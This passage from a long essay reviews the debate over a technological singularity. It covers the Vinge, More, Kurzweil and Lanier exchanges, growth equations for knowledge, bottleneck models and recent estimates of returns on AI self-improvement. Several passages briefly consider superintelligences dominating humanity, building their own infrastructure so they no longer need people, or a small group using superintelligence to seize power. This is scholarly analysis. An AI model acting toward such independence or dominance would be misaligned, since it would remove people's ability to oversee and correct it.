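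John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, doubted that there was any acceleration to explain. In a reply to Kurzweil's Edge talk in March 2002, he agreed that human-level AI would revolutionize society, but thought it needed new ideas that might take five years or five hundred. He also argued that the 19th century had changed people's lives faster than the 20th. Crossing North America took an expedition at the start of the 19th century, and by 1869 there was a railway. The same century brought the telegraph, anaesthesia and electric light. McCarthy thought that a month without 20th-century inventions would be much less stressful than a month without 19th-century ones.

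His test favours older inventions whatever the pace of progress, because later inventions depend on them. A month without electricity is also a month without television and computers. But he was right that Kurzweil's claim needs a measure of progress, and that the change in people's lives is a reasonable one.

### What a fast mind would still need

More, too, expected a slower transition than Vinge did, partly because of what he thought intelligence depends on. In his 1998 comment, he accepted that running a human-level mind faster would give a weak kind of superintelligence, but speed doesn't necessarily make a mind deeper. (Vinge himself had said that a dog thinking at high speed still couldn't play chess.) A faster mind would still have to carry out experiments, wait for the results, and get help from slower minds. He thought that a few such minds would make little visible difference to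 the world, and that millions working together would bring some impressively quick improvements but no sudden break with the past. After all, plenty of human-level minds were already studying the mind, and they hadn't worked out how to make a smarter one.

That last argument leaves out an advantage of machines. Kurzweil observed in the Edge talk that he couldn't download his knowledge of French to someone else, but one machine could pass on whatever it had learned to the others. A community of such machines might therefore progress in ways that a community of psychologists can't.

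More's second argument is that a superintelligence, however clever, would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines to change the world. It would mostly have to work at the pace of large organizations, which would be slower than the superintelligence but would still run the economy. As it became part of that economy, it would speed everything up a little. So More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". But he allowed that physical changes could come quickly if full-blown nanotechnology (the ability to build things atom by atom) and robotics arrived first. This exception fits the entangled-cause view well, because the same mind would have a much larger effect in a world with those tools than in one without them.

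Vinge barely touched on money or cooperation in his answer to More. He said he still expected the change to be extremely fast, but hoped he was wrong because a slow one would be much safer. He was more interested in how machines might fail to reach even human level, and for that case he invented "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each thousandfold increase in hardware power would then improve software by the same amount. Vinge didn't claim that the law was true, but he suggested how people could find out. If programming remained deterministic engineering, he would bet on Murphy. If the most powerful systems came to look more like animals than machines, he thought a Singularity was likely. Today's neural networks are much closer to the second description, since they acquire their abilities through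 training and their makers can't fully predict what they will do.

Vinge came nearer to answering More in his reply to Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer. Benford had argued that every runaway process meets some resistance. He said that power supplies and support systems fail, and that even those who far outthought the rest of us would have to deal with us to get anything physical done. Vinge thought they would soon have their own infrastructure and wouldn't need the rest of us.

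This is the right sort of reply, since an intelligent system that can build its own power stations has removed one limit on itself. But it would have to build the first of them with other people's money and tools. Once it had its own infrastructure, it would no longer depend on people, but it would depend on energy and equipment just as much as before.

Max More returned to these brakes in his 2002 dialogue with Kurzweil. Steel mills, electricity and the telephone had each taken decades to have widespread effects, and inventors had produced fuel cells decades before anyone was ready to use them on a large scale. He also thought programming tools were improving slowly. He expected the psychological and social brakes to disappear once people fully understood minds and societies, but he thought that would happen only near the Singularity, so these brakes would slow progress almost until then.

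Kurzweil replied that adoption times were shrinking too, and offered a chart of how long various technologies had taken, from invention, to reach a quarter of the US population. He flatly denied that slow sectors hold back fast ones. Some people still ploughed with oxen, he said, and this hadn't appreciably slowed Intel's work on microprocessors. He also said that other companies would do better than those that couldn't change.

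Intel needs nothing from farmers who plough with oxen, so they can't hold it back. But it does need customers who can put faster chips to use, and More was talking about those companies. The chart doesn't fully answer him either, because it shows how soon people acquired a technology, while More's complaint was that businesses had owned computers for decades before they reorganized to benefit from them. Kurzweil is more persuasive about companies that refuse to change, because competitors who use the technology well can take their business. Such companies therefore slow progress less where competition is strong, but replacing them also takes time.

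More and Kurzweil disagreed little about the date, and Kurzweil reckoned they might be only five years apart. More objected to the step from "highly likely" to "inevitable". He thought that people who believed the Singularity was inevitable might stop taking responsibility for the future. He had already met advocates of longer life who didn't exercise because they expected medicine to cure ageing in time. He added that people waiting for a treatment can still die during a delay that is short and local on the scale of history.

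### Better hardware, the same software

In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and a pioneer of virtual reality, accepted that hardware was improving exponentially but complained at length that software was not. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index his files. His new laptop was far faster in every way, but the same job ran overnight.

He gave several reasons. Doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the work. Different parts of a computer improve at different rates, so the slower ones create bottlenecks, as in his laptop, where disks had grown faster than the connections to them. Software is also brittle, and large programs fill up with old code that nobody dares to change. Moore's law made this worse by pushing programmers to release new versions before they had time to do the work well.

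Lanier also argued that whatever can change fast can't change very much. Germs can quickly evolve resistance to a drug, but would need a very long time to evolve into owls. In computers, as in biology, slow-changing layers protect the fast-changing ones and largely determine what the whole system can do. Lanier said only that this might be an inherent trade-off. If it is a general rule, one part that improves rapidly won't make everything else improve with it.

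Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, called this "engineer's pessimism", the mistake of people so absorbed in today's difficulties that they underrate steady exponential progress. He recalled that in the mid-1980s, biochemists who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome were sceptical of a plan to finish it in 15 years. He told Lanier to try doing real work on a 15-year-old computer. He said programs felt slow because users kept asking for more functions, and that software that landed aircraft was very reliable. Kurzweil also thought, correctly as later AI has shown, that machine intelligence didn't require people to write ever larger brittle programs, because neural networks and other self-organizing methods could produce complex behaviour that nobody had programmed step by step.

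But Kurzweil's own figures for ordinary software support Lanier. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power a given sum could buy doubled every year. Over 24 years, programmers become 16 times as productive, and the same sum buys about 17 million times as much computing power. Both grow exponentially, as he said, but programmers will soon be the scarce input in any project that needs a lot of programming and computing, however cheap chips become.

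Kurzweil also had to explain why transport was no longer improving as quickly. Lanier had blamed lock-in, the difficulty of replacing a system once many other things depend on it. Kurzweil answered that people had less need to travel because they could communicate so well, which left little pressure for a new kind of transport. That may be true, but it means an exponential trend can end because people no longer want more of something. A general law of accelerating technology then has to depend on demand as well as invention.

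Lanier's deepest objection was about responsibility. He too expected huge and sudden changes from technology, but he thought they would be the work of "individual people who do specific things". He believed that treating technology as if it had a will of its own let people avoid responsibility. Kurzweil agreed that our destiny is in our hands, though he counted our technology as part of "our hands". He added that only the exponential pace of evolution was inevitable, not any particular story of the 21st century. This is a weaker claim than his remarks about destiny in the Edge talk suggest, and it leaves a great deal for people to decide.

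### Who dominates what

Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, denied that superintelligent machines would necessarily dominate. He defined a "Dominant AI" as one that takes control of every area in which people care about being in charge, and thought it highly questionable that one would appear within decades. A very intelligent machine might not want that much control, or might not be able to get it. He noted that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. Such a machine also wouldn't necessarily compete with people for resources. Humans and bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, depending on what "dominant" means. If the machines found a niche that people hardly used, much of human life could go on as before.

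Vinge found the comparison especially interesting and agreed that nobody has dominated the bacteria. He suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster, but he worried that second-rate and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck on Earth with us. The worry is fair, because humans have no interest in the niches of most of the species they have wiped out, and many of those species lived on land that people wanted for something else.

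Nielsen's comparison also shows that the local dominance claim is incomplete unless it specifies which outcomes count. Asking what determines a city's layout gives a very different answer from asking what lives in its soil. The outcomes, like the ranges in Northcott's test, have to be chosen in advance, because otherwise advocates and critics can always find one that supports their side.

The journalist Forrest Sawyer also brought up bacteria in his reply to the Edge talk, but he used them to argue against inevitability as well. Kurzweil had called the exponential growth of intelligence part of "the destiny of evolution". Sawyer answered that viruses and bacteria could easily be more successful than people, judged by biomass and prospects of long-term survival. He thought our existence was hardly evidence that "nature loves intelligence", and he doubted that primate intelligence would last,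 because the growing human population was damaging its environment. He thought human decisions and environmental shocks like the one that ended the Cretaceous period would shape the near future.

Sawyer's argument about destiny is stronger than his argument about success. How common or long-lived a lineage is doesn't determine how much it affects everything else. Even a short-lived one can transform a planet, although bacteria are common and long-lived and have also transformed one. But his doubt about whether intelligence will survive is serious, and Vinge shared it. When the science fiction writer David Brin listed self-destruction among the possible futures, Vinge replied that it was quite plausible. He thought that intelligence being "a self-lethal adaptation" would be a better explanation than a Singularity for why we see no aliens. An intelligence that destroys itself is certainly the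 main cause of what happens next, but its growth is not a lasting trajectory.

The Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg looked at whether a small group could use a new technology, such as superintelligent AI, to gain power over everyone else. For this to happen, no other technology could be able to counter it, even one as simple as hiding. The group would also need enough of a lead to stop rivals from developing anything similar, a way to detect their attempts, and the will to act despite the risk of desperate counterattacks. Nuclear weapons didn't meet these conditions, since the United States couldn't stop other countries from building them. Sandberg thought superintelligence probably wouldn't either, because competing groups would be working on earlier versions. Modern technology also takes specialists in so many fields that a small group can't easily get far ahead in all of them. He guessed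 that the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely was somewhere between a small nation and the entire world economy in size.

His argument works well against the idea of a single dominant machine or laboratory. It works less well against the claim that intelligence in general dominates, because that could be true in a world of many competing superintelligences, even if none of them had control. His point about specialists also assumes that experts are people who have to be hired.

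The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the opposite view. His comment included a thought experiment that comes close to a test of local dominance. If there were nanotechnology but no superintelligence, he expected very fast progress by present standards but no Singularity, because designing complex machines and medical instruments would still be so hard. If there were superintelligence but no nanotechnology, he thought there might still be one. Vinge agreed about the first case and expected progress there to level off. So both men thought that intelligence made the larger difference. This is the right kind of comparison, but nobody had tested either case, and the conclusion rests on the intuitions of two people who already expected a Singularity.

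Bostrom also believed that superintelligences would eventually arrange matter to suit their values. One might fill the universe with pleasure and another with park benches, although he found it hard to see why anyone would build the second. Both outcomes sound like local dominance at its strongest, and both universes would be equally full of intelligence. They would differ only because the builders had given their superintelligences different values. Even if intelligence determines how much of the universe changes, something else may determine what it changes into.

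### Measuring whatever is about to peak

The AI researcher Alexander Chislenko questioned why people were focusing on computing power. He argued that observers pay most attention to the quantity that is about to peak, because it is the most exciting trend of the day. They first watched the population explosion, then turned to energy consumption when population growth slowed, and to expansion into space when growth in energy use slowed. By 1998 they were watching computer memory and speed. At each stage, all of history looked like preparation for the current explosion, and people forgot what had excited them before.

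He also doubted that more computing power would be enough. If researchers could already model the intelligence of a small insect, then a million times the memory and speed would give them "a lot of very fast insects". Anything more intelligent would need better design methods, which slow humans would have to invent or computers would have to evolve.

Vinge accepted that people behave as Chislenko described, but argued that computing power was a special case. He thought there was an objective reason to watch it, because it has a plausible connection with the creation of superhuman intelligence. This is a reasonable answer, since people's mistaken focus on population and energy doesn't show that they were wrong about computers. But those earlier mistakes do give us a reason to ask for evidence beyond the curve itself, and Vinge's argument depended on the link between hardware and intelligence,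 which Chislenko's insect example put in doubt.

Lanier raised a related doubt in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), asking whether exponential trends predict anything or only connect milestones that someone has chosen. Kurzweil replied that the curves became clearer as he added more points, and challenged him to find a calculating device from 1901 that gave better value than the machines of 2001. This is a good reply for computers, because price and speed can be measured and anyone can add another machine to the chart. It doesn't answer the objection for lists of great events in the history of life, because whoever compiles the list must also decide what counts as an event.

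Yudkowsky made much the same point about the whole debate in a parody of the King James Bible, in which each expert sees the Singularity in terms of their own profession, as if they had invented it. The nanotechnologist sees control over matter, and the economist sees a revolution like the earlier ones. Yudkowsky included himself as the "cognitive engineer", who loves intelligence and so declares it the source of all power.

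In his formal comment, though, Yudkowsky had written that a Singularity comes to every intelligent race that doesn't destroy itself first, and that it is good. Vinge was drawn to this claim but distrusted it. He observed that many of the most successful ideologies had also told people that something was both good and inevitable, whether or not it was true. He added that such claims are sometimes true, and that people should watch events, compare them with the scenarios they had imagined, and take part as constructively as they could.

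### Firms and markets as superhuman minds

Sullivan made the most radical suggestion, that superhuman intelligence had existed for some time. He wrote on the list that people were already saying no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, and he argued that companies did understand them. A chief executive has an ordinary human mind but bases decisions on far more thinking than any one person could do. Sullivan described the market as an ocean of minds that trade thoughts and desires through language, writing and prices. People in it form large organizations when they need them, such as the one that sent astronauts to the Moon, and dissolve them afterwards.

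On this view, rich societies differ from poor ones in how their people are connected. Sullivan held that individuals in the West were much like individuals elsewhere, but better organized and better educated. Mass literacy, reliable contracts, secure property, trust and a working price system let them cooperate on projects too big for any one person to grasp. He thought that joining brains directly would transform what it is like to be a person, but might raise economic output only modestly.

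Vinge already partly held this position. In his reply to Hanson, he imagined a superhuman creature whose top-level self was not much deeper than a human's and coordinated a vast amount of thinking beneath it, much like a chief executive. When he ranked his scenarios for the list, he recalled an audience member at a 1982 AI conference telling him that the gradual merging of people and machines had happened centuries ago.

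Sullivan's comparison of societies is the right kind of test for local dominance, because individual intelligence is roughly constant across the societies while their institutions vary. If the societies differ enormously, institutions are the stronger cause. But he offered no measurements, and the societies also differed in energy, capital and history, so the comparison can't show that institutions alone caused the differences.

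The argument also depends on what he counted as intelligent. If a company is a mind, its contracts and accounts are parts of that mind, and the success of companies is evidence for the dominance of intelligence. If only brains and computers count, the same success supports the rival view, because institutions improved while brains stayed the same. Neither definition is wrong, but an argument has to use the same one throughout. Someone who credits intelligence with everything companies have achieved can't then expect a single very clever machine, with no company around it, to achieve as much.

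## What growth equations imply about the power of intelligence

Early arguments about feedback were mostly verbal and didn't establish how strong the feedback has to be. Kurzweil and Moravec also worked it out in equations, in a 1999 exchange that Kurzweil reproduced in his dialogue with More. The equations bear mainly on the local dominance claim, because in their simplest form knowledge and computing power depend only on each other. They are little help with the inevitability claim, because they assume some knowledge at the start.

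### From knowledge to computers and back

Kurzweil let W stand for the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V for the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. He assumed that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V, and that V is proportional to W, because people who know more build better computers. Without the constants, this gives

dW/dt = V and V = W, so dW/dt = W

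Knowledge therefore grows in proportion to itself, which is exponential growth. If it doubles in two years, it doubles again in the next two.

Moravec thought this was too pessimistic, because innovations often multiply each other's effects. One might halve the computation a job needs, another might double the speed of a chip with the same number of gates, and a third might fit twice as many gates into the same space. Together they make the computer eight times as good, and ten such innovations would make it 1,024 times as good. So he replaced V = W with V = exp(W), which gives

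dW/dt = exp(W)

If W starts at 0, then V = 1/(1 − t). Computing power is 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9, 100 at t = 0.99 and infinite at t = 1.

The two men settled on something in between, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and so the gains don't all multiply. Moravec then looked for the weakest assumption that would still make W infinite in finite time. He found that V = exp(√W) was strong enough and that V = W was not. V = W² was also strong enough, and Kurzweil took it seriously because knowledge might increase both the power of each computer and the resources people devote to computing. With a small constant added to get it started, W then follows the tangent function and becomes infinite at t = π/2, or about 1.57. Kurzweil didn't expect anything real to become infinite, but he was struck by how easily the formulas did. He concluded that the choice between a "wall"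 and a "surge" depended on "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions".

### The missing exponent

A single equation covers V = W, V = W² and everything between and below them that is a power of W:

dW/dt = W^p

The exponent p measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the discovery of more. Doubling W doubles the pace of discovery if p is 1, less than doubles it if p is lower, and more than doubles it if p is higher. If W starts at 1, then W = e^t when p = 1, and W = (1 + (1 − p)t)^(1/(1 − p)) otherwise. The table shows W at four dates.

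| p | t = 1 | t = 5 | t = 9 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 12 | 30 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 2.59 | 58 | 613 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 148 | 8,103 | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 2.87 | 1,024 | 10 billion | infinite |

At t = 1, the results for p = 1 and p = 1.1 differ by less than 6 percent, and nobody can measure the world's knowledge that precisely. At t = 10, the result for p = 1 is about 22,000, while the result for p = 1.1 has just become infinite. The conclusion therefore depends on the exponent, which the equation doesn't determine, so Kurzweil and Moravec had to choose it by thinking about what innovations are like.

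Philosophers who argue for an intelligence explosion also choose an exponent, usually implicitly. Chalmers assumes that more intelligent designers are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems, which gives p = 1 if each generation takes equally long. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom models the rate of improvement as design effort divided by the difficulty of making further progress. As Thorstad explains in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming that effort is proportional to intelligence and difficulty is inversely proportional to it, which gives p = 2. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* is about the missing quantity, which he calls the return on cognitive reinvestment.

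Moravec couldn't say exactly where infinity first appears between V = W and V = W². In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives a test: growth reaches infinity on a definite date if the time each small gain takes, added up all the way to infinity, has a finite total. If dW/dt = W log W, the total is infinite, so knowledge outgrows every exponential but is finite at every date. This intermediate zone is very narrow, and raising W to the power 1.001 is enough to reach infinity on a definite date.

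### A second exponential, from money

Kurzweil also thought that the rate of exponential growth was itself growing exponentially, and he explained this by adding money. If spending on computation, N, grows exponentially, then (again without the constants)

dW/dt = N × W, where N = e^t

He made a slip in solving this, and his printed answer is a constant raised to a multiple of t and then to another multiple of t, which simplifies to a constant raised to t². In that formula, the growth rate rises by the same amount every year, for example from 10 percent to 12 and then 14, whereas in a true double exponential it rises by the same *factor*. His equations give a true double exponential, which is W = exp(e^t − 1) if W starts at 1 and all constants are set to 1. At t = 3, this is about 194 million, while his printed formula gives about 8,100. The slip doesn't affect his forecasts, because the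 curve he fitted to the history of computing is a double exponential.

The source of the extra speed matters more for local dominance. Kurzweil assumed that spending would grow, and if it stays constant, his model goes back to ordinary exponential growth. So in this version, the acceleration comes from investors spending more. A defender of local dominance could reply that better computers attract the money. That is plausible, but the strength of that link also needs measuring.

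### When thinking has to wait

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 60 of them spent thinking and 40 waiting for experiments. If a machine does the thinking 100 times faster, the project takes 40.6 days, so it goes about 2.5 times as fast. Even a machine that thought infinitely fast would save only another 0.6 days.

Before the machine arrives, doubling the speed of thought saves 30 days and doubling the speed of the experiments saves 20, so thinking has the larger effect. Afterwards, doubling the speed of thought saves about seven hours, while doubling the speed of the experiments still saves 20 days. Thinking now takes so little time that the speed of the experiments has become the strongest cause, a change the entangled-cause view requires.

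In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei suggested talking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence adds when everything else stays the same. In the example, the return is large at first and then falls almost to zero.

But the 40 days of waiting may not be fixed. A better thinker might choose more informative experiments or replace some of them with simulations. If that halved that time, the project would take 20.6 days and go nearly five times as fast. So we need to know how far thinking can substitute for the other inputs.

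Economists describe this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, one input can't replace another at all, and replacement gets easier as σ rises. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used σ in a model of an economy made up of many tasks, all of which are needed. When σ is below 1, rapid progress in some tasks can't sustain explosive growth while others lag, because the slow tasks come to determine the economy's pace.

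Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies this model to AI research. Suppose AI can do a share α of the research tasks and has unlimited computing power for them. The human researchers move to the remaining tasks, and total research can then rise by at most a factor of

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

If AI does 60 percent of the tasks and σ is 0, the limit is 2.5, as in the project above. If σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, the limit is about 10. When AI does 90 percent of the tasks, the limits for the same two values of σ are 10 and about 366. So bottlenecks limit what intelligence can achieve, but the limit can be far above anything people are used to.

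In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ for cognitive labour and computing power in AI research. Their main model implies that the two can easily replace each other, but when they allow for the growing size of the experiments that leading companies need, they estimate a σ close to 0. Under the first result, AI researchers could speed up progress without many more chips, which the second largely rules out.

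### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs very strong evidence, and he gives four further reasons to doubt it.

- Good ideas get harder to find, as Hanson had also argued in 1998. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one.
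- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work can be sped up but the rest can't, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster.
- Chips run into physical limits, such as heat and the size of atoms, and new factories cost billions of dollars.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power had brought at best linear gains in performance.

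Thorstad also objects to the evidence for high exponents. Chalmers argues that the difference in intelligence between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for one to design a computer and the other to design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but worse at designing computers. Bostrom assumes that machine intelligence doubled every 18 months under constant research effort, and infers that progress gets easier. Thorstad rejects both the doubling and the constant effort, since keeping up Moore's law took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

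This is a good answer to Bostrom's argument for p = 2, but it doesn't show that p is below 1. A commenter on *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Thorstad's paper, pointed out that improvements can get harder and still come faster if the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose each doubling of ability takes one and a half times as much work as the last but also doubles the speed of the researchers. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If each takes three times as much work instead, progress slows.

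By Thorstad's own figures, the effort needed to improve chips rose eighteenfold in about four decades, while the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold in five decades. The number of human researchers didn't grow as fast as the number of transistors. If the number of AI researchers did, even roughly, the supply of research would rise far faster than the difficulty of improving chips. Progress would still depend on factories, capital and experiments, so these bottlenecks are a more serious problem for an intelligence explosion than the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

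Thorstad's argument from linear gains is weaker because it depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so, as Ord points out, a steady rise in rating is also an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and it is unclear which scale is more natural. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially. One widely used candidate is now the "time horizon" of the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI completes half the time. Tadepalli reports that it has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. But it is an imperfect measure of intelligence. Ord notes that it could become infinite if a system never failed at the kinds of task in the test, even if the system still learned slowly or lacked creativity.

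The commenters also disagreed about how long fast growth would have to last. One asked why a few days wouldn't be enough. Someone replied that growth that soon slows would produce something like the rise in human population since 1800, impressive but hardly comparable to crossing the edge of a black hole. Thorstad cites a 1960 model in which continued hyperbolic growth made the human population infinite in 2026, but actual population growth slowed. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise predicts that friction in finite systems will bend hyperbolic growth into an S-curve.

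For local dominance, though, how high growth levels off matters more than whether it does. An S-curve has the same shape whether it levels off a little above human ability or a million times higher.

### Growth in steps

Smooth equations also leave out the time each improvement takes. People or machines have to design, train and test an AI system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

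When p = 2, knowledge that starts at 1 becomes infinite at t = 1 in the smooth version. If growth instead happens in steps that each take one unit of time and add the square of current knowledge, knowledge goes from 1 to 2 to 6 to 42 to 1,806, and then to more than 3 million. It stays finite at every later step too, and the same is true for any fixed step length, however much each step adds.

Ord proves that growth in steps reaches infinity by some date only if two conditions hold. The steps have to get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and the gains have to add up without limit. The four-year scenario that Hanson drew from Yudkowsky, in which each step takes half as long as the last, meets both. Ord traces the same arithmetic to Ray Solomonoff in 1985. But if the nth step takes 1/n of a year, the total time grows without limit, so ability stays finite at every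 date, even if each step multiplies it by an astronomical factor.

In practice, each kind of step probably takes some minimum time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives examples: decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology, months for a better way to train models, and seconds for changes to the software around a model. The fast steps are likely to run out of improvements to make if the slow ones stall. Ord thinks a plausible explosion would begin with exponential growth at human speed, accelerate as AI takes over the research, settle into much faster exponential growth, and finally level off.

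He adds that change could be dramatic without an explosion. If AI merely made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

His analysis also implies that measurements taken now are evidence of whether growth will reach infinity but can't settle it, because the answer depends on the whole curve, including the part that hasn't happened. If an AI's ability grew by 10 percent one month, then 20, then 30, and the rate kept rising by equal amounts, its growth would follow a constant raised to t², the same form as Kurzweil's misprinted formula. Many people would wrongly conclude from the first three months that it was heading for infinity.

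### What researchers have measured

Tadepalli measures two kinds of progress that an intelligence explosion would need if the numbers of chips and human researchers stayed the same. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing yields on those tasks. Improving efficiency alone leaves research limited by the tasks that still need people, while improving capability alone spreads the same computing power over more tasks. Neither is enough by itself, even in a model of pure thinking that leaves out laboratories and factories.

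For each kind, Tadepalli estimates a return. The return on efficiency is the number of times it doubles for each doubling of the total research done so far. The return on capability is the same thing for the limit that the remaining human tasks set. Progress feeds itself only if both returns are above 1. (This return is a different number from p, but when AI does the research, p rises above 1 exactly when the lower return does.)

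| | Central estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Return on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Return on capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

The efficiency figure comes from AI systems becoming about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates of similar returns, including 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times and got an explosion in 49 percent of cases, but warns that the 49 percent is not a probability, because the data are too poor to support one. The share of cases with an explosion rises from zero when efficiency progress is in the slowest fifth of its range to 85 percent when it is in the fastest fifth.

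The model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so it may make an explosion look easier than it is. Ord observes, however, that models based on efficiency describe an explosion of *labour*, in which the number of researchers grows but their quality stays the same. AI could also do research on making itself more intelligent, so these models may understate what is possible.

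Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the strength of the feedback more directly. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Based on how much AI companies say the technology helps their engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been roughly 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the feedback has been getting stronger but is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration. They found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI researchers, and they say that the "returns to intelligence" are still poorly understood.

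Whether the feedback is strong enough may also depend on how organisations deal with each other. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which companies that share their improvements can together reach self-amplifying progress when none of them could alone. The AI systems might be equally intelligent with or without the sharing, so the difference would come from an institutional arrangement.

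Even a real explosion might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues separate the abilities that improve algorithms from those that matter to the wider economy. Algorithms are easy to test, so AI could get better at improving them at an accelerating rate, while getting better much more slowly at work that is hard to check or for which there is little data. Intelligence would then be the main cause of change in AI research, but not necessarily elsewhere.

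## Whether the material matters

When Smart called information processing "matter-independent", he conflated two claims. One is that the same intelligent function can run in different materials. The other is that no material limits its growth. People can get from London to Edinburgh by car, train or plane, so the journey doesn't depend on any particular vehicle. But every vehicle has a top speed, and none can go faster than light. Similarly, intelligence might run well in both neurons and silicon and still be limited in each.

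### The same function in different materials

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that works on a tape of squares, each of which is blank or holds a symbol. The machine reads one square at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. For every combination of state and symbol, a table of rules lists what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next.

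A machine that checks whether a row has an even or odd number of marks needs only two states for the counting, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", changes state at each mark, and writes down its state when it reaches a blank. After three marks, it writes "odd". Someone who flipped a light switch or turned over a coin at each mark would get the same answer.

Turing then put the table on the tape. A table is only a list of symbols, so he could design a universal machine that reads the table of any other machine and does whatever that machine would do. Any device that can act as a universal machine can therefore run any program, given enough memory, whatever its parts are made of.

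In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam applied a similar idea to minds, using pain as his example. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, quotes his conditions, and the reasoning behind them is roughly this:

1. A table can describe an organism too, if it gives the probability of each next state for every state and input.
2. To be in pain is to have the right kind of table and to be receiving the right kind of input.
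3. The table covers how states lead to one another, but leaves out what they are made of.
4. So creatures made of different materials could be in the same mental state.

Philosophers call this multiple realizability. The question here is what a system can do, not whether a machine with the right table would really feel pain, which belongs to the dispute over machine consciousness.

Unlike Putnam's theory about minds, Turing's result is a proof. It shows that a universal machine can give the same output as any other machine for the same input. To apply this to intelligence, we also have to assume that brains compute, or that a computation can do the same job. The proof doesn't account for speed, energy or size, since Turing's machine has an endless tape and no limits on energy or time.

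Those omissions matter a great deal. A language model performs roughly 100 trillion calculations to answer a prompt, according to Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. A person doing one calculation a second with a pencil would take about three million years to reach the same answer, which would be too slow for deciding whether to brake a car. Intelligence includes choosing actions that reach goals, so a system whose correct answers always come far too late has very little of it.

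Language models are better evidence than animals that intelligence doesn't depend on the material. They run on silicon and can hold conversations and write software, which only brains could do before. An octopus can solve problems with a brain organized very differently from ours, but both brains are made of neurons.

### Copying a brain

Chalmers gave a reason to expect machine intelligence that doesn't depend on anyone discovering how intelligence works. He defined emulation as a simulation of the brain's internal processes that is detailed enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour, and argued:

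1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will be able to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI of at least human level.
4. So there will be such AI before long, unless something like a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it.

By "before long" he meant within centuries. He supported the first premise by arguing that every organ, including the brain, seems to be a system of parts that obey physical laws. For the second, he argued that any machine is made of physical processes, which a simulation can follow as closely as we like. The third is nearly true by definition, because he measured intelligence by behaviour.

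The physicist Roger Penrose held that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer could reproduce. Chalmers replied that, if so, we could build artificial systems that use those processes too. His conclusion would still hold, since AI doesn't have to be an ordinary computer. But substrate independence would be more limited, because only materials that supported the right quantum processes would work.

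The second premise also leaves out that simulating a brain particle by particle would take vastly more work than the brain itself does. Chalmers's argument is a good reason to think that intelligence is possible outside brains, but someone who accepts it could still believe that intelligence in any other material would take far too many resources to be practical.

### Thagard's energy argument

The philosopher Paul Thagard made that expense the basis of a case against substrate independence in 2022. He argued:

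1. Information processing in the real world depends on energy.
2. Energy depends on material substrates.
3. So information processing depends on material substrates.
4. So substrate independence is false.

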